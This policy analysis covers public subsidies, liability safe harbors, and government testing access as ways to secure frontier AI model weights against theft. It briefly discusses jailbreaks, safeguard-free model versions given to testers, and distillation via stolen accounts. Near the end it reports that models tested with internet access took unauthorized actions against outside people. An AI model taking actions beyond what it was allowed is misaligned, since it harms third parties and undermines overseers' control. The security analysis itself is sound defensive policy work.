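A company that gets free security advice still has to pay for the fixes, and a government can help with that expense in several ways. It can give a grant for part of a project and require the company to pay the rest, known as the matching share. It can offer tax relief by letting the company subtract some of its security spending from its tax bill. If a regulator sets the company's prices, as with many electric utilities, the regulator can let the company pass the cost on to customers. The government can also fund research that many companies could use.

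### How large the subsidy must be

Suppose a security measure costs $100 million. It is worth $30 million to the company and $400 million to society as a whole, because most of the harm from a theft would fall on others. The company won't spend $100 million to get $30 million in benefit, so a grant must cover at least $70 million before the company has a reason to go ahead.

Suppose a security measure costs 100 and is worth 30 to the company. If the government pays half, the company has to spend 50, so it declines. If the government pays 75, the company spends 25 and accepts. A tax credit works in much the same way if the company owes enough tax to use it.

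Now suppose the company already planned to spend 40 on new cameras and locks and includes them in its application. A grant covering 70 percent of the 140 total would be 98. The new measure needed only 70, and the other 28 pays for equipment the company would have bought anyway, so it adds nothing to security. The public still gets a good deal, but the 28 could have helped another applicant.

An auditor would struggle to detect when a grant has paid for security the company would have bought anyway. Invoices show that the company bought security cameras, but not what it would have done without the grant, and the company has an incentive to say it would have bought nothing. Its past budgets are some evidence, though it can postpone a purchase until a grant is available. Tax relief is especially prone to this problem if every company that buys eligible equipment can claim it.

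### Grants to ports

The US government has subsidized seaport security since 2002. The Port Security Grant Program pays port authorities, local governments and private companies for projects such as patrol boats, cameras and better cybersecurity. It allocated nearly $2.5 billion through 2011, according to GAO's *Port Security Grant Program*, and awarded $690 million from 2018 through 2024, according to GAO's *Port Security* (2025).

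The Port Security Grant Program did not at first require recipients to pay a share of project costs. DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Port Security Grant Program* (2005) found that the program also had no income test and did not consider whether a project was a normal cost of doing business. One grant of more than $25,000 bought surveillance and alarm equipment for a luxury complex with gambling, restaurants and a spa, a project that local reviewers had ranked last of 61. Another, of more than $55,000, helped pay for lighting, cameras and badges at a gas storage facility whose parent company had already agreed to sell its gas division for $115 million. The inspector general asked why the facility did not already have lighting.

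The inspector general could not prove that these companies would have paid for the equipment themselves. Public recipients also had weak projects. In the second and third rounds, $32.4 million went to private projects that national reviewers had rated below average or worse, and $34.6 million to public projects rated that low. Officials were trying to spend all the available money and spread it widely.

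The Department of Homeland Security then directed the next round toward the 66 ports at highest risk, according to a follow-up by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2006). Private recipients must now generally pay 50 percent of a project's cost, while public bodies and nonprofits pay 25 percent. This requirement discourages frivolous projects because recipients must spend some of their own money. But it does little to stop a company from claiming for something it already planned to buy, since the grant still pays half. It may also exclude the projects that most need a subsidy, such as the measure worth 30 in the example.

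The evidence that the grants reduced risk is mostly indirect. GAO found that 91 percent of the money awarded from 2018 through 2024 went to projects that reviewers expected to reduce an important local vulnerability moderately or significantly, but reviewers made those judgments before the work was done. Members of all nine port security committees that GAO interviewed said the grants had reduced risk. At one port, attempted intrusions fell after a recipient built a barrier. At another, cameras and boats helped catch someone who had dropped pipe bombs onto vessels. However, some of the people interviewed had received grants, and interviewees generally found the improvement hard to quantify.

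In 2011, GAO urged the department to set a schedule for measuring the program's performance. In September 2025, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the program, was still introducing a tool to measure how much the grants reduced risk.

FEMA also had trouble steering the money. It wanted half of the 2020 funds to go to cybersecurity, but projects mainly for cybersecurity received 12 percent. Recipients said they struggled to get grants to replace cameras, servers and software that had worn out or become obsolete. An AI developer that builds its defenses with a grant could face the same problem a few years later.

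### Grants to organizations with less money

A grant is more likely to add security if the recipient could not otherwise afford the work. The Nonprofit Security Grant Program helps places of worship, community centers and other nonprofits at risk of attack pay for cameras, access controls, training and cybersecurity. Its annual funding grew from $25 million in 2005 to about $275 million in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soft Targets and the Nonprofit Security Grant Program* (2026).

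Even so, FEMA approved only about 1,600 of 6,000 applications for 2025, according to Jewish Insider's *FEMA approves only 27% of 2025 Nonprofit Security Grant applications* (2026). FEMA announced the results nearly a year after applications opened, when the deadline for the 2026 grants had already passed. A similar delay would be a serious problem for an AI developer trying to protect a model it plans to release in a few months.

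Outsiders also can't easily tell what the money achieved. The government does not publish recipients' names because it considers them sensitive, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nonprofit Security Grant Program* (2023) warned that this makes it harder for Congress to confirm that the grants work. Grants to AI developers would probably involve even more secrecy. The effects of other homeland security grants are also hard to evaluate without clear measures and open reporting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State and Local Homeland Security* (2026).

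Congress authorized $250 million over five years for a Department of Energy security program for rural, municipal and small investor-owned utilities. In November 2023 the department offered $70 million for security technology, technical assistance and training. It also ran a competition with $7.25 million in cash prizes and gave free training to more than 600 energy workers. These figures don't measure whether the utilities became harder to attack. Training makes sense for a small utility that lacks experts as well as money. A similar program would do less for a leading AI developer, which can hire experts.

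### Letting customers pay

In 2021 Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity sales, to use the rates utilities charge to encourage them to invest in cybersecurity. A utility normally recovers an expense from customers without earning a return on it. FERC's *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023) lets utilities treat certain security expenses as an asset, so they can spread the expense over up to five years and earn a return on the part they have not yet recovered.

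For example, suppose a utility spends $5 million on network monitoring and recovers $1 million a year from customers. If it also earns 10 percent on the unrecovered balance at the start of each year, customers pay an extra $1.5 million over five years. Part of that compensates the utility for waiting for its money, and only the rest is a reward.

FERC had also proposed a bonus of two percentage points on the utility's return on equity, the profit it may earn on shareholders' money. In the example, the bonus would have been worth at most $300,000. Consumer advocates and some state regulators objected to the cost. Michigan's regulator argued that the financial risk of a cyberattack already gave utilities a much stronger reason to invest. FERC dropped the bonus, concluding that the other incentive it had proposed was enough.

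By September 2024 no utility had applied for FERC's cybersecurity incentives, according to Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven’t FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024). The law firm thought the likely reasons included the small sums involved and the cost of a complex filing that opponents could contest. According to the American Public Power Association, Commissioner James Danly had dissented from the incentive rule, arguing that it did not follow Congress's instruction to encourage investment.

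FERC designed the rule to avoid paying for what utilities would do anyway. The spending must be voluntary and materially improve security. It must also differ materially from anything the utility was already doing more than three months before it applied, unless it is for membership in a program that shares information about threats. The incentive ends if the measure becomes mandatory. These protections are sensible, but they make applying for a modest benefit more work.

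A utility can also earn the incentive by meeting an approved mandatory standard before it takes effect. Congress could similarly pay AI developers that reach SL4 before a law requires it. FERC acknowledged the risk that the people drafting a standard might lengthen the waiting period so that companies can collect more.

The rest of the scheme would be hard to copy. No regulator sets AI developers' prices, and a developer that raised them to pay for better security could lose customers to a rival that did not.

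### A national effort to reach SL5

Nevo's proposal for reaching SL5, published by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), combines research, government services and construction. The White House would coordinate the work over two to three years.

| Area | What the government would do |
|---|---|
| Software | Help developers audit their code, and fund tools to rewrite insecure software or prove mathematically that it works as intended |
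| Hardware | Fund tamper-resistant components, share some government technology and trace where parts come from |
| Staff | Develop background checks, advise on access controls and help employees who receive threats |
| Facilities | Study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, build small pilots and then build full-scale centers |
| Security operations | Attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises and share intelligence about foreign threats |

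The proposal gives no total budget and estimates only that full-scale SL5 data centers would require "tens of billions" in funding, many times what the port program has spent since 2002. The government would own these centers and run them through partnerships with private organizations, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories. The earlier pilots would run models but not train them, and could house a model in an emergency if it turned out to be dangerous or strategically important.

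IFP argues that the market won't provide enough of this security. If a foreign state hid a flaw in a model for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits might not suffer. A developer that spent heavily on security could also fall behind rivals that did not. The proposal would therefore prepare the defenses before deciding who must use them. This avoids slowing developers down now, but the defenses won't protect any model weights until someone installs them.

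Public money is easiest to justify for research that no single company would fund. Suppose a more secure AI chip costs 300 to develop and would be worth 60 to each of six developers. Together they would gain 360, but none of them would pay 300 for a benefit of 60, especially if its rivals could use the result for free. They could split the bill, but each might hold back and let the others pay. A government that funded the work could make the design available to all six.

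Here the government is also less likely to pay for something that would have happened anyway, though a chip maker might already be developing the same feature for banks or other customers. IFP wants the research to continue from the laboratory through to a commercial product, and in those later stages it is harder to tell public research from a company's own product development.

The executive order of June 2026 does much less than this. It directs agencies to identify federal grant funding for advanced AI vulnerability detection, according to Ropes & Gray. Such grants could help organizations find flaws in their software.

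### Should taxpayers help very rich companies?

Google and Meta are among the world's most profitable companies, so a grant to either would be much harder to defend than one to a synagogue or a rural utility. The inspector general's 2005 review quoted Tom Ridge, the homeland security secretary in 2004, as saying that year, "We can't go around using public money for every private sector need." The review recommended an income test or a cost-benefit analysis for private applicants at ports. An income test would probably exclude both Google and Meta.

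But a company that can afford security may still not want to buy it. A rich company in the first example has no more reason than a poor one to spend 100 on a measure worth 30 to it. A mandate could make it pay the full 100, and taxpayers would pay for little beyond enforcement. That is a strong argument against subsidizing defenses that developers already know how to build. The argument is weaker for SL5, because a law can't make a company install technology that does not exist yet.

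Subsidies also raise a question of fairness. Taxpayers already pay for defense against foreign states, and few people would expect a company to fight off a foreign army by itself. But AI developers chose to build something that foreign states want to steal, and they keep the profits. Subsidies can also penalize a developer that paid for its own defenses early, since its slower rivals get help with theirs. Companies that expect grants therefore have a reason to put off buying security themselves.

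### What a grant could require

A grant agreement could deal with some of these problems by setting conditions:

- The grant covers only measures beyond a stated baseline, such as SL3, and excludes work the company has already begun.
- The government holds back part of the money until a red team has tried and failed to copy the weights.
- The company maintains the defenses for a set number of years, and repays the grant if it removes them or sells the facility.
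- The company shares what it learns with other developers, as far as secrecy allows.

Testing would give the government better evidence than it has from most of the port grants. But each condition makes the money less attractive, and the utilities' response to FERC shows that companies may ignore an incentive that is too small to justify the effort. A few million dollars would not matter much to a developer that spends hundreds of millions on training a model.

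Officials may also attach conditions unrelated to security. In July 2026, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained that states applying for homeland security grants had to report whether local recipients had diversity practices or did work that "involves supporting aliens". An AI developer that employs many foreign-born researchers might prefer to pay for its own security rather than answer such questions.

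## Do liability protections persuade companies to join?

Congress can also offer companies a safe harbor, which protects them from lawsuits if they meet stated conditions. This costs the Treasury almost nothing. US lawmakers have offered safe harbors to companies that share warnings about hackers, sell antiterrorism products, or follow a recognized security standard.

| Law | What the company must do | What it is protected from | What it can still face |
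|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Share or receive threat information by the law's rules | Lawsuits and antitrust claims over the sharing, and public disclosure of what it shared | Lawsuits over the weak security that let hackers in |
| SAFETY Act of 2002 | Get federal approval for a product or service, and carry insurance | Damages above the insured amount after an act of terrorism, and sometimes all damages | Ordinary liability after any other event |
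| Ohio Data Protection Act of 2018 | Follow a written security program based on a recognized standard | Negligence and similar claims after a breach of personal data | Contract claims and regulators |

### Protection for sharing warnings

Before 2015, company lawyers often advised against telling competitors or the government about an attack. According to Lawfare, worries about lawsuits and antitrust law discouraged sharing in almost every sector, even where the risk was unclear. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act, which is separate from the agency CISA) to remove those worries.

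The 2015 Act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a malicious website or a description of how hackers broke in, and defenses against such threats. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits against companies for sharing or receiving this information according to the Act's rules, or for monitoring their own networks. An AI developer could therefore tell its rivals which software flaw hackers had used against it without fearing a lawsuit from the software's maker.

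Before sharing, the company must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat, according to the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. The same section lets competitors exchange indicators and help each other deal with threats without breaking antitrust law. That antitrust protection would not clearly cover an agreement among AI developers to delay new models until all of them reached SL4.

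A company that shares information with the federal government is protected from lawsuits only if it uses an approved channel, generally one run by the Department of Homeland Security. A developer that sent a warning directly to CAISI might not be protected. Under a separate provision, officials generally can't use the information in an enforcement action against the company, but they can use it when writing cybersecurity rules.

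The 2015 Act does not excuse poor security, so customers can still sue a company for failing to protect data that hackers stole. The Act also does not require companies to share warnings or act on them, so a company can receive warnings from others without contributing any.

### The SAFETY Act's two tiers

After September 11, 2001, companies feared that a single terrorist attack could bankrupt the maker of a scanner that failed to stop it. The SAFETY Act limits that risk for products and services that the Department of Homeland Security approves at one of two levels.

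Designation, the lower level, caps the seller's liability for an act of terrorism at the amount of liability insurance the department requires it to carry. The department can't require more than the seller can buy without unreasonably distorting the product's price. If the department requires $50 million of insurance and an attack causes $2 billion in losses, the victims together can recover at most $50 million from the seller. The Act also bars punitive damages.

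To grant certification, the higher level, the department must also find that the product works as intended and is safe to use. The seller can then use the government contractor defense, which normally protects companies that build equipment to the government's specifications, and may therefore owe nothing. A court must presume that the defense applies unless someone proves fraud or willful misconduct in the seller's application.

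The department has approved hundreds of products and services, from explosives detectors to the National Football League's guidelines for stadium security. In 2015 the security company FireEye announced certification for two cybersecurity products. The approvals show that companies value the protection, but they don't show whether the companies would have sold the same products without it.

No court is known to have applied the cap. The closest test followed the 2017 mass shooting at a Las Vegas concert, where a contractor with SAFETY Act certification had provided security. MGM Resorts, which owned the venue, sued more than 1,000 victims in 2018, seeking a ruling that the Act barred their claims. MGM later agreed to settle for up to $800 million, so the courts never decided the question. The homeland security secretary had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, a declaration the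 Act requires before its protections apply.

That requirement would also limit the Act's value to an AI developer. Under the Act, an attack counts as terrorism only if it uses a method designed or intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. A spy's theft of model weights would probably not qualify, although a later attack using the stolen model might.

### State laws that reward a recognized standard

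Ohio's law gives a company a defense in court if it had a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as NIST's or the ISO 27000 standards. The program can be simpler for a small company or one with less sensitive data. Utah, Connecticut, Iowa and Texas later passed their own versions. Connecticut's law blocks only punitive damages, and the Texas law covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

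It is hard to count how many companies have responded to these laws, because companies don't register for the Ohio defense. A company raises the defense after being sued and must then prove that it followed its program, so it may still face an expensive case. The laws also concern personal data, so they fit model weights poorly. And a company can satisfy a general framework without being able to stop a foreign intelligence service.

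### Did protection lead to more sharing?

Participation is best documented for the 2015 Act because the government runs a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), that passes warnings between members' computers. The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
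|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The legal protection was in force throughout these years, so it can't explain the fall. An earlier inspector general review, reported by The Record, attributed the loss of participants partly to CISA's lack of a strategy to recruit and keep them. The volume dropped mainly because one federal agency stopped taking part in 2022, a decision unrelated to fear of private lawsuits. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* describes how the agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators, left because of security concerns.

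The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March and supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to all members. The number of non-federal participants had fallen from 252 in 2020 to 87.

Even a large number of indicators may not be very useful. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information, even as membership grew. The ten private participants who gave their views for the 2025 review found AIS useful, but the inspector general had asked 135 participants.

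The 2015 Act may have done more for sharing between companies than for sharing through AIS. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Information Sharing Law’s Lapse Would Disrupt Progress* argues that the Act's clearest successes came from this kind of sharing between companies. Banks and retailers, for example, began exchanging warnings that antitrust concerns had previously discouraged. But not all such sharing resulted from the Act. Industries had been setting up sharing centers since about 1999, and the security chief of Health-ISAC, the health industry's center, said before the lapse that the centers would continue with or without the Act.

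Congress eventually decided that voluntary sharing was not enough. A 2022 law requires certain infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents and ransom payments to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes this as a substantive change, made because officials lacked a complete picture of attacks across the country. The 2015 law still operates alongside the newer one because early warnings shared under it can prevent attacks, whereas incident reports come afterward.

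### What happened when the protection lapsed

The 2015 Act expired on September 30, 2025, which gave a rough test of how much companies depended on it. CyberScoop reported one forecast that sharing would fall by 80 to 90 percent. Others doubted this, and some of the organizations issuing warnings benefited from the law. Most people agreed, though, that decisions about sharing would move from security chiefs to lawyers. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the lapse did not make sharing illegal, and information that companies had already shared stayed protected.

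Congress restored the Act about six weeks later. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concluded that sharing had slowed but "did not collapse". Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, reported that companies were less willing to share with the federal government and that less information seemed to be coming back. But he saw almost no effect among Health-ISAC's own members, according to Paubox, an email security company. A software industry representative said companies were consulting lawyers more often before sharing.

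Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, also saw little change. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said the uncertainty might instead have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. A cybersecurity adviser at the law firm Venable, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, had also predicted that new agreements would slow the most. This matters for AI developers because many of the arrangements they would need are new.

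The evidence is mostly impressions from people who wanted Congress to renew the law, so their reports that little changed are more convincing than their warnings. The lapse also coincided with a government shutdown and followed deep staff cuts at CISA, either of which could explain why officials shared less information. Six weeks may also have been too short for companies to change their habits, especially if they expected Congress to restore the protection.

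Congress has since renewed the Act through short extensions. The first ran through January 30, 2026, as Inside Privacy reported. After another lapse of a few days, the president signed a second extension on February 3, retroactive to the original expiration date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A stopgap funding bill then extended the Act to December 11, 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

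In early December the Act was days from expiring again. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defense bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has refused a long renewal without new limits on government pressure over online speech. A company that joins a partnership for its legal protection therefore has to consider that Congress could let the protection expire over a dispute that has little to do with threat sharing.

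### Does the 2015 Act cover stolen weights and AI flaws?

The Act does not mention AI, but its definitions are broad. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cybersecurity threat includes an action through a computer system that may harm the confidentiality of information stored on it. An indicator can include a description of what the attacker took. Model weights are stored information, so a developer that shared details of a hack aimed at its weights would probably be protected.

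Other ways of stealing from a developer are harder to fit into the definitions. An employee who memorizes an algorithmic insight and repeats it to a rival may never do anything improper on a computer. Distillation is hard to fit because the Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. That exclusion might apply to an attacker who opened ordinary consumer accounts and asked many questions, though not to one who used stolen passwords. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but wants Congress to add distillation attacks explicitly.

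The Act covers weaknesses that help an attacker defeat the controls protecting a system or its data, so whether it covers an AI vulnerability depends on what the flaw lets someone do. A flaw that an AI model finds in a bank's software clearly qualifies, and so does a trick that makes a chatbot reveal another customer's files. A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus is more doubtful, because it need not compromise any system or data.

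The same uncertainty affects the clearinghouse for software flaws that the president ordered in June 2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises participants to confirm that the data they exchange stays within the 2015 Act's safe harbor. It also warns that opponents in a lawsuit could subpoena the data.

### A safe harbor for AI developers

Some proposals would offer AI developers much wider protection. Dean Ball has suggested that private bodies, licensed and overseen by government, certify developers that volunteer. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, also relied on private certifiers, and its original version gave certified developers a defense against claims for injury or property damage. It did not pass that year. Both plans deal mainly with harm from using a model, but lawmakers could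 also require certified developers to have protection against theft, such as SL4.

Whether developers would accept that condition depends on how much the protection is worth. Suppose a security measure costs a developer 100 and is worth 30 to it apart from the protection. Even with the measure in place, the developer faces a 5 percent chance of a theft followed by lawsuits costing 500. A safe harbor that blocked those lawsuits would save it an expected 25. The total benefit of 55 is less than the cost of 100, so the developer would still decline.

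The real savings could be even smaller, because much of the damage from a theft would be to national security, and few people could sue over that. A customer whose data was stolen along with the weights would have an obvious claim, and shareholders might sue. But someone hurt by a foreign government's use of the stolen model would have trouble proving that the developer was legally responsible.

Lawmakers could make the offer more attractive by extending the liability protection to lawsuits unrelated to theft. If blocking claims over the ordinary use of its models saved the developer another 80, the total benefit would be 135 and it would accept. The public would get better protection of the weights, but people injured by the developer's products would lose compensation. A developer that expected few lawsuits of any kind would still have little reason to join.

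A safe harbor can also weaken the pressure on careless companies. Florida's governor vetoed a bill like Ohio's in 2024, arguing that broad protection for companies that only substantially complied with a standard could leave consumers' data less secure. This objection is weak against the 2015 Act, which leaves companies liable for bad security, but much stronger against a safe harbor for meeting a standard, because a developer protected at SL3 would get no further legal benefit from reaching SL4.

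Supporters can reply that the present pressure is weak and vague. A developer doesn't know in advance what a court will consider reasonable, and could spend heavily on security and still lose. A published standard would give it a definite target, and officials could raise the standard as attackers improved. Mitch and colleagues list withdrawing benefits as one way to enforce security rules, so a certifier could suspend a developer's liability protection if the developer's security weakened.

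The timing of the checks would also matter. Under a law like Ohio's, a court examines the company's defenses only after a breach and a lawsuit, when the weights would already be gone. Reviewing defenses before granting protection, as the SAFETY Act does with products, is a better model for AI, provided the reviewers test whether the defenses work. Even with liability protection, a developer would have to pay for those defenses, and at SL5 it would have to rebuild data centers and change how its researchers work.

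## Who protects a model once government testers have access to it?

An intruder can steal a model through its testers even if the developer has paid to strengthen its own security. Each new site, account and person with access gives the intruder another way in, and the developer may control none of them.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks of outside testing. An attacker might steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it, get around its safeguards or steal a tester's login details. Testers might also expose material by accident or keep their access after the work ends. The British defense think tank RUSI published the paper, with Google's support, after consulting 39 experts. The paper covers private testers and leaves out government regulators, but most of these risks come with access, whoever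 employs the tester.

### Four forms of access

The table runs from the least exposure to the most. Its last column covers CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Form of access | What testers can learn | What could leak | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through the developer's interface | What the model does for a user | Login details and the model's answers | CAISI and AISI |
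| Versions with safeguards removed | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | An unrestricted model, and ways around the safeguards | CAISI and AISI |
| Testing on the developer's premises | How the model works inside | Notes, and whatever the testers remember | None found |
| Weights in a government facility | Almost anything about the finished model | The whole model, permanently | Unclear |

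Letting testers only query a model carries the least risk because the weights stay on the developer's servers and the developer can monitor or close the tester's account. But a thief with the login details could use an unreleased model or collect its answers to train another model, a technique called distillation. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that hackers linked to the Chinese state have taken data from valuable targets using stolen API keys, which let one program log in to another.

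When a model refuses, testers cannot tell whether it could have done the task. Developers therefore often reduce or remove safeguards on the models they give CAISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Testers have also received internal information. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both bodies versions of its models that ranged from no safeguards to full safeguards, along with documents on how the safeguards worked, a record of known weaknesses and live classifier scores. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for AISI, including prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors.

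A thief could use these materials even without the weights. A stolen account could give access to a powerful model that rarely refuses requests, and a stolen test report could show how to defeat the safeguards on the public version. But withholding these materials would make the tests less useful. CAISI found two new security flaws in an OpenAI product, which the company fixed within one business day, and AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the in-depth access both companies gave.

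Testers who visit the developer can study a model's internal workings on its machines, so the developer doesn't have to send out a copy. They could still remember an algorithmic insight and repeat it elsewhere. The accounts from NIST, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI don't describe such visits.

Copying the weights to a government facility allows the widest range of tests, including further training of the model, but this access is also the hardest to revoke if someone steals the file. NIST's announcement mentions testing in classified environments but not whether the weights move there. According to CSIS, the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory runs OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer, which presumably holds the weights. Los Alamos uses the models for research rather than testing before release, but the arrangement shows that a developer will sometimes let a government site run its models.

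Keeping the government's test questions secret may make transfers of model weights more common. If officials sent questions from the classified benchmark to a developer's ordinary servers, company staff or an intruder could read them. Testing inside a classified facility would protect the questions but could put the weights at a second site.

### What protections are known

The June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets requirements for government access that cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, insider risk, use and nondisclosure. It does not define any of these, and a legal analysis on Mondaq notes that this leaves open the safeguards for weights and trade secrets. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the unpublished August framework was supposed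 to spell them out.

Some of the reported terms are sensible. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 reports that models under review would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. It is unclear whose employees the limits cover. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes them to cover the developer's staff. If so, fewer people could steal the model during the review, but the company's researchers might be largely unable to use it for up to 30 days.

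Officials also asked for models as close to release as possible, so agencies don't get early versions. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* argues that this kind of delay is dangerous. It estimates that developers' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, and one of its proposals is to give agencies access as soon as a company has a better model. That would make the government less likely to be surprised by a new hacking ability, but it would also give more people access, for longer, to the models a foreign state most wants.

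The reported review also involves officials from various parts of the administration, so there are more accounts to protect. Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026) reported that companies still didn't know who would have access to their models. Company representatives could not scan or photograph the final document in August, so they were relying mostly on memory, which would make it hard for a company to hold an agency to a promise about deleting files.

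Federal law provides some protection whatever the framework contains. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. A separate law sets a prison term of up to 15 years for stealing trade secrets for a foreign government. These penalties may deter a disloyal official, but they don't require an agency to secure its network. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that companies can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself.

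Staff clearances help with the same problem, but the public record doesn't show whether everyone who tests models for CAISI or under the framework has one. People with clearances, including the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, have also caused some of the worst US leaks.

The order's reference to "use" matters because the NSA both judges the models and hacks foreign targets. Without a limit on use, an agency that received a model for testing could also use it in its own operations. Ropes & Gray adds that a foreign developer's home government may object if the developer submits a model to a US intelligence agency.

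RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the US order came without a public account of what access involves, while the access powers in the EU's AI Act are published. It also reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because the office is a regulator. A tester that developers work with voluntarily may therefore see more than a regulator does, but on terms that are harder for outsiders to judge.

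### Trusted partners

Trusted partners can use a covered model after the government's review and before its general release. The June order also directs CISA to help agencies and critical infrastructure operators, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get such models where appropriate. Many of these organizations have small security teams.

Most partners would probably use the model through the developer's interface, so a hacker who broke into a partner such as a hospital wouldn't get the weights but could still get an account. Suppose 100 partners each give 50 employees access, and hackers steal an average of one account in 1,000 during the early-access period. They would steal five accounts on average, with a less than 1 percent chance of stealing none. The developer would have to assume that somebody hostile was using the model and look for signs of it.

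Vetting can reduce this risk, but the rules are unknown. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the trusted-partner title has no established criteria and proposes that NIST publish some. When the Commerce Department partly lifted its controls on Anthropic's models in June, it let specific partners and their foreign employees use them, according to the America First Policy Institute. There is no public explanation of how officials vetted those employees.

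The federation also wants federally funded research centers to check the government's assessments of models. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. They could catch the NSA's mistakes, but each would be another organization with access to the models.

### Are government systems safer?

Government agencies know a lot about foreign spies but have a poor record of securing their own systems. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. US officials blamed China. The files described applicants' debts, relatives and foreign contacts, which could help a spy decide which cleared employee to approach.

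The three agencies that led the framework's design have each had a serious breach:

- In December 2024 the Treasury told Congress that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had reached staff computers and unclassified documents. They had stolen a digital key from BeyondTrust, a company that provided remote technical support.
- In January 2024 hackers entered a CISA system that held security plans from high-risk chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken the plans, but warned the companies that it was possible.
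- In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA. Other hackers then used one of the tools in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

These cases don't prove that a developer's systems are safer than the government's, since OpenAI and Anthropic also appear unable to keep out a capable state. The Treasury and personnel office breaches involved unclassified systems. A classified network should be much harder to enter, though CSIS cautions that even networks with no outside connection can be breached.

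A government copy is usually an additional copy, so it increases the risk of theft even if the government's site is safer than the developer's. Suppose the developer's copy has a 10 percent chance of being stolen in a year and the government's has a 2 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − (0.90 × 0.98), or about 11.8 percent.

British officials are working on some of these weaknesses. On October 1, 2026, AISI published an update on recent security changes to its evaluations and the remaining work. The government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a joint research program by AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the science department on how to protect model weights. Test environments also need to contain the model, because models that AISI tested with internet access in July 2026 took unauthorized actions against outside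 people and organizations.

### Lessons from drugs and pesticides

Other agencies have handled valuable company secrets for decades. A drug company must tell the Food and Drug Administration how it makes a product, and the law forbids the agency's staff from revealing trade secrets about the process. Pesticide makers give similar information to the Environmental Protection Agency, whose employees face up to a year in prison for willfully disclosing protected data. Contractors who receive the data must take security precautions and face the same penalties.

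Pesticide law also bars the agency from knowingly giving a company's data to businesses that make or sell pesticides abroad. When the agency releases data, it must record who received them and tell the company. An AI agreement could similarly require the government to record which officials, contractors and partners had used a model and to tell its developer.

Companies have some recourse if the government breaks a promise of confidentiality. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's secret data could be property under the Constitution. If the government had promised to keep the data confidential and then disclosed them or used them to help a competitor, it might owe compensation. The case was about deliberate use and disclosure, so it would be less helpful to a developer if hackers stole its model from an agency.

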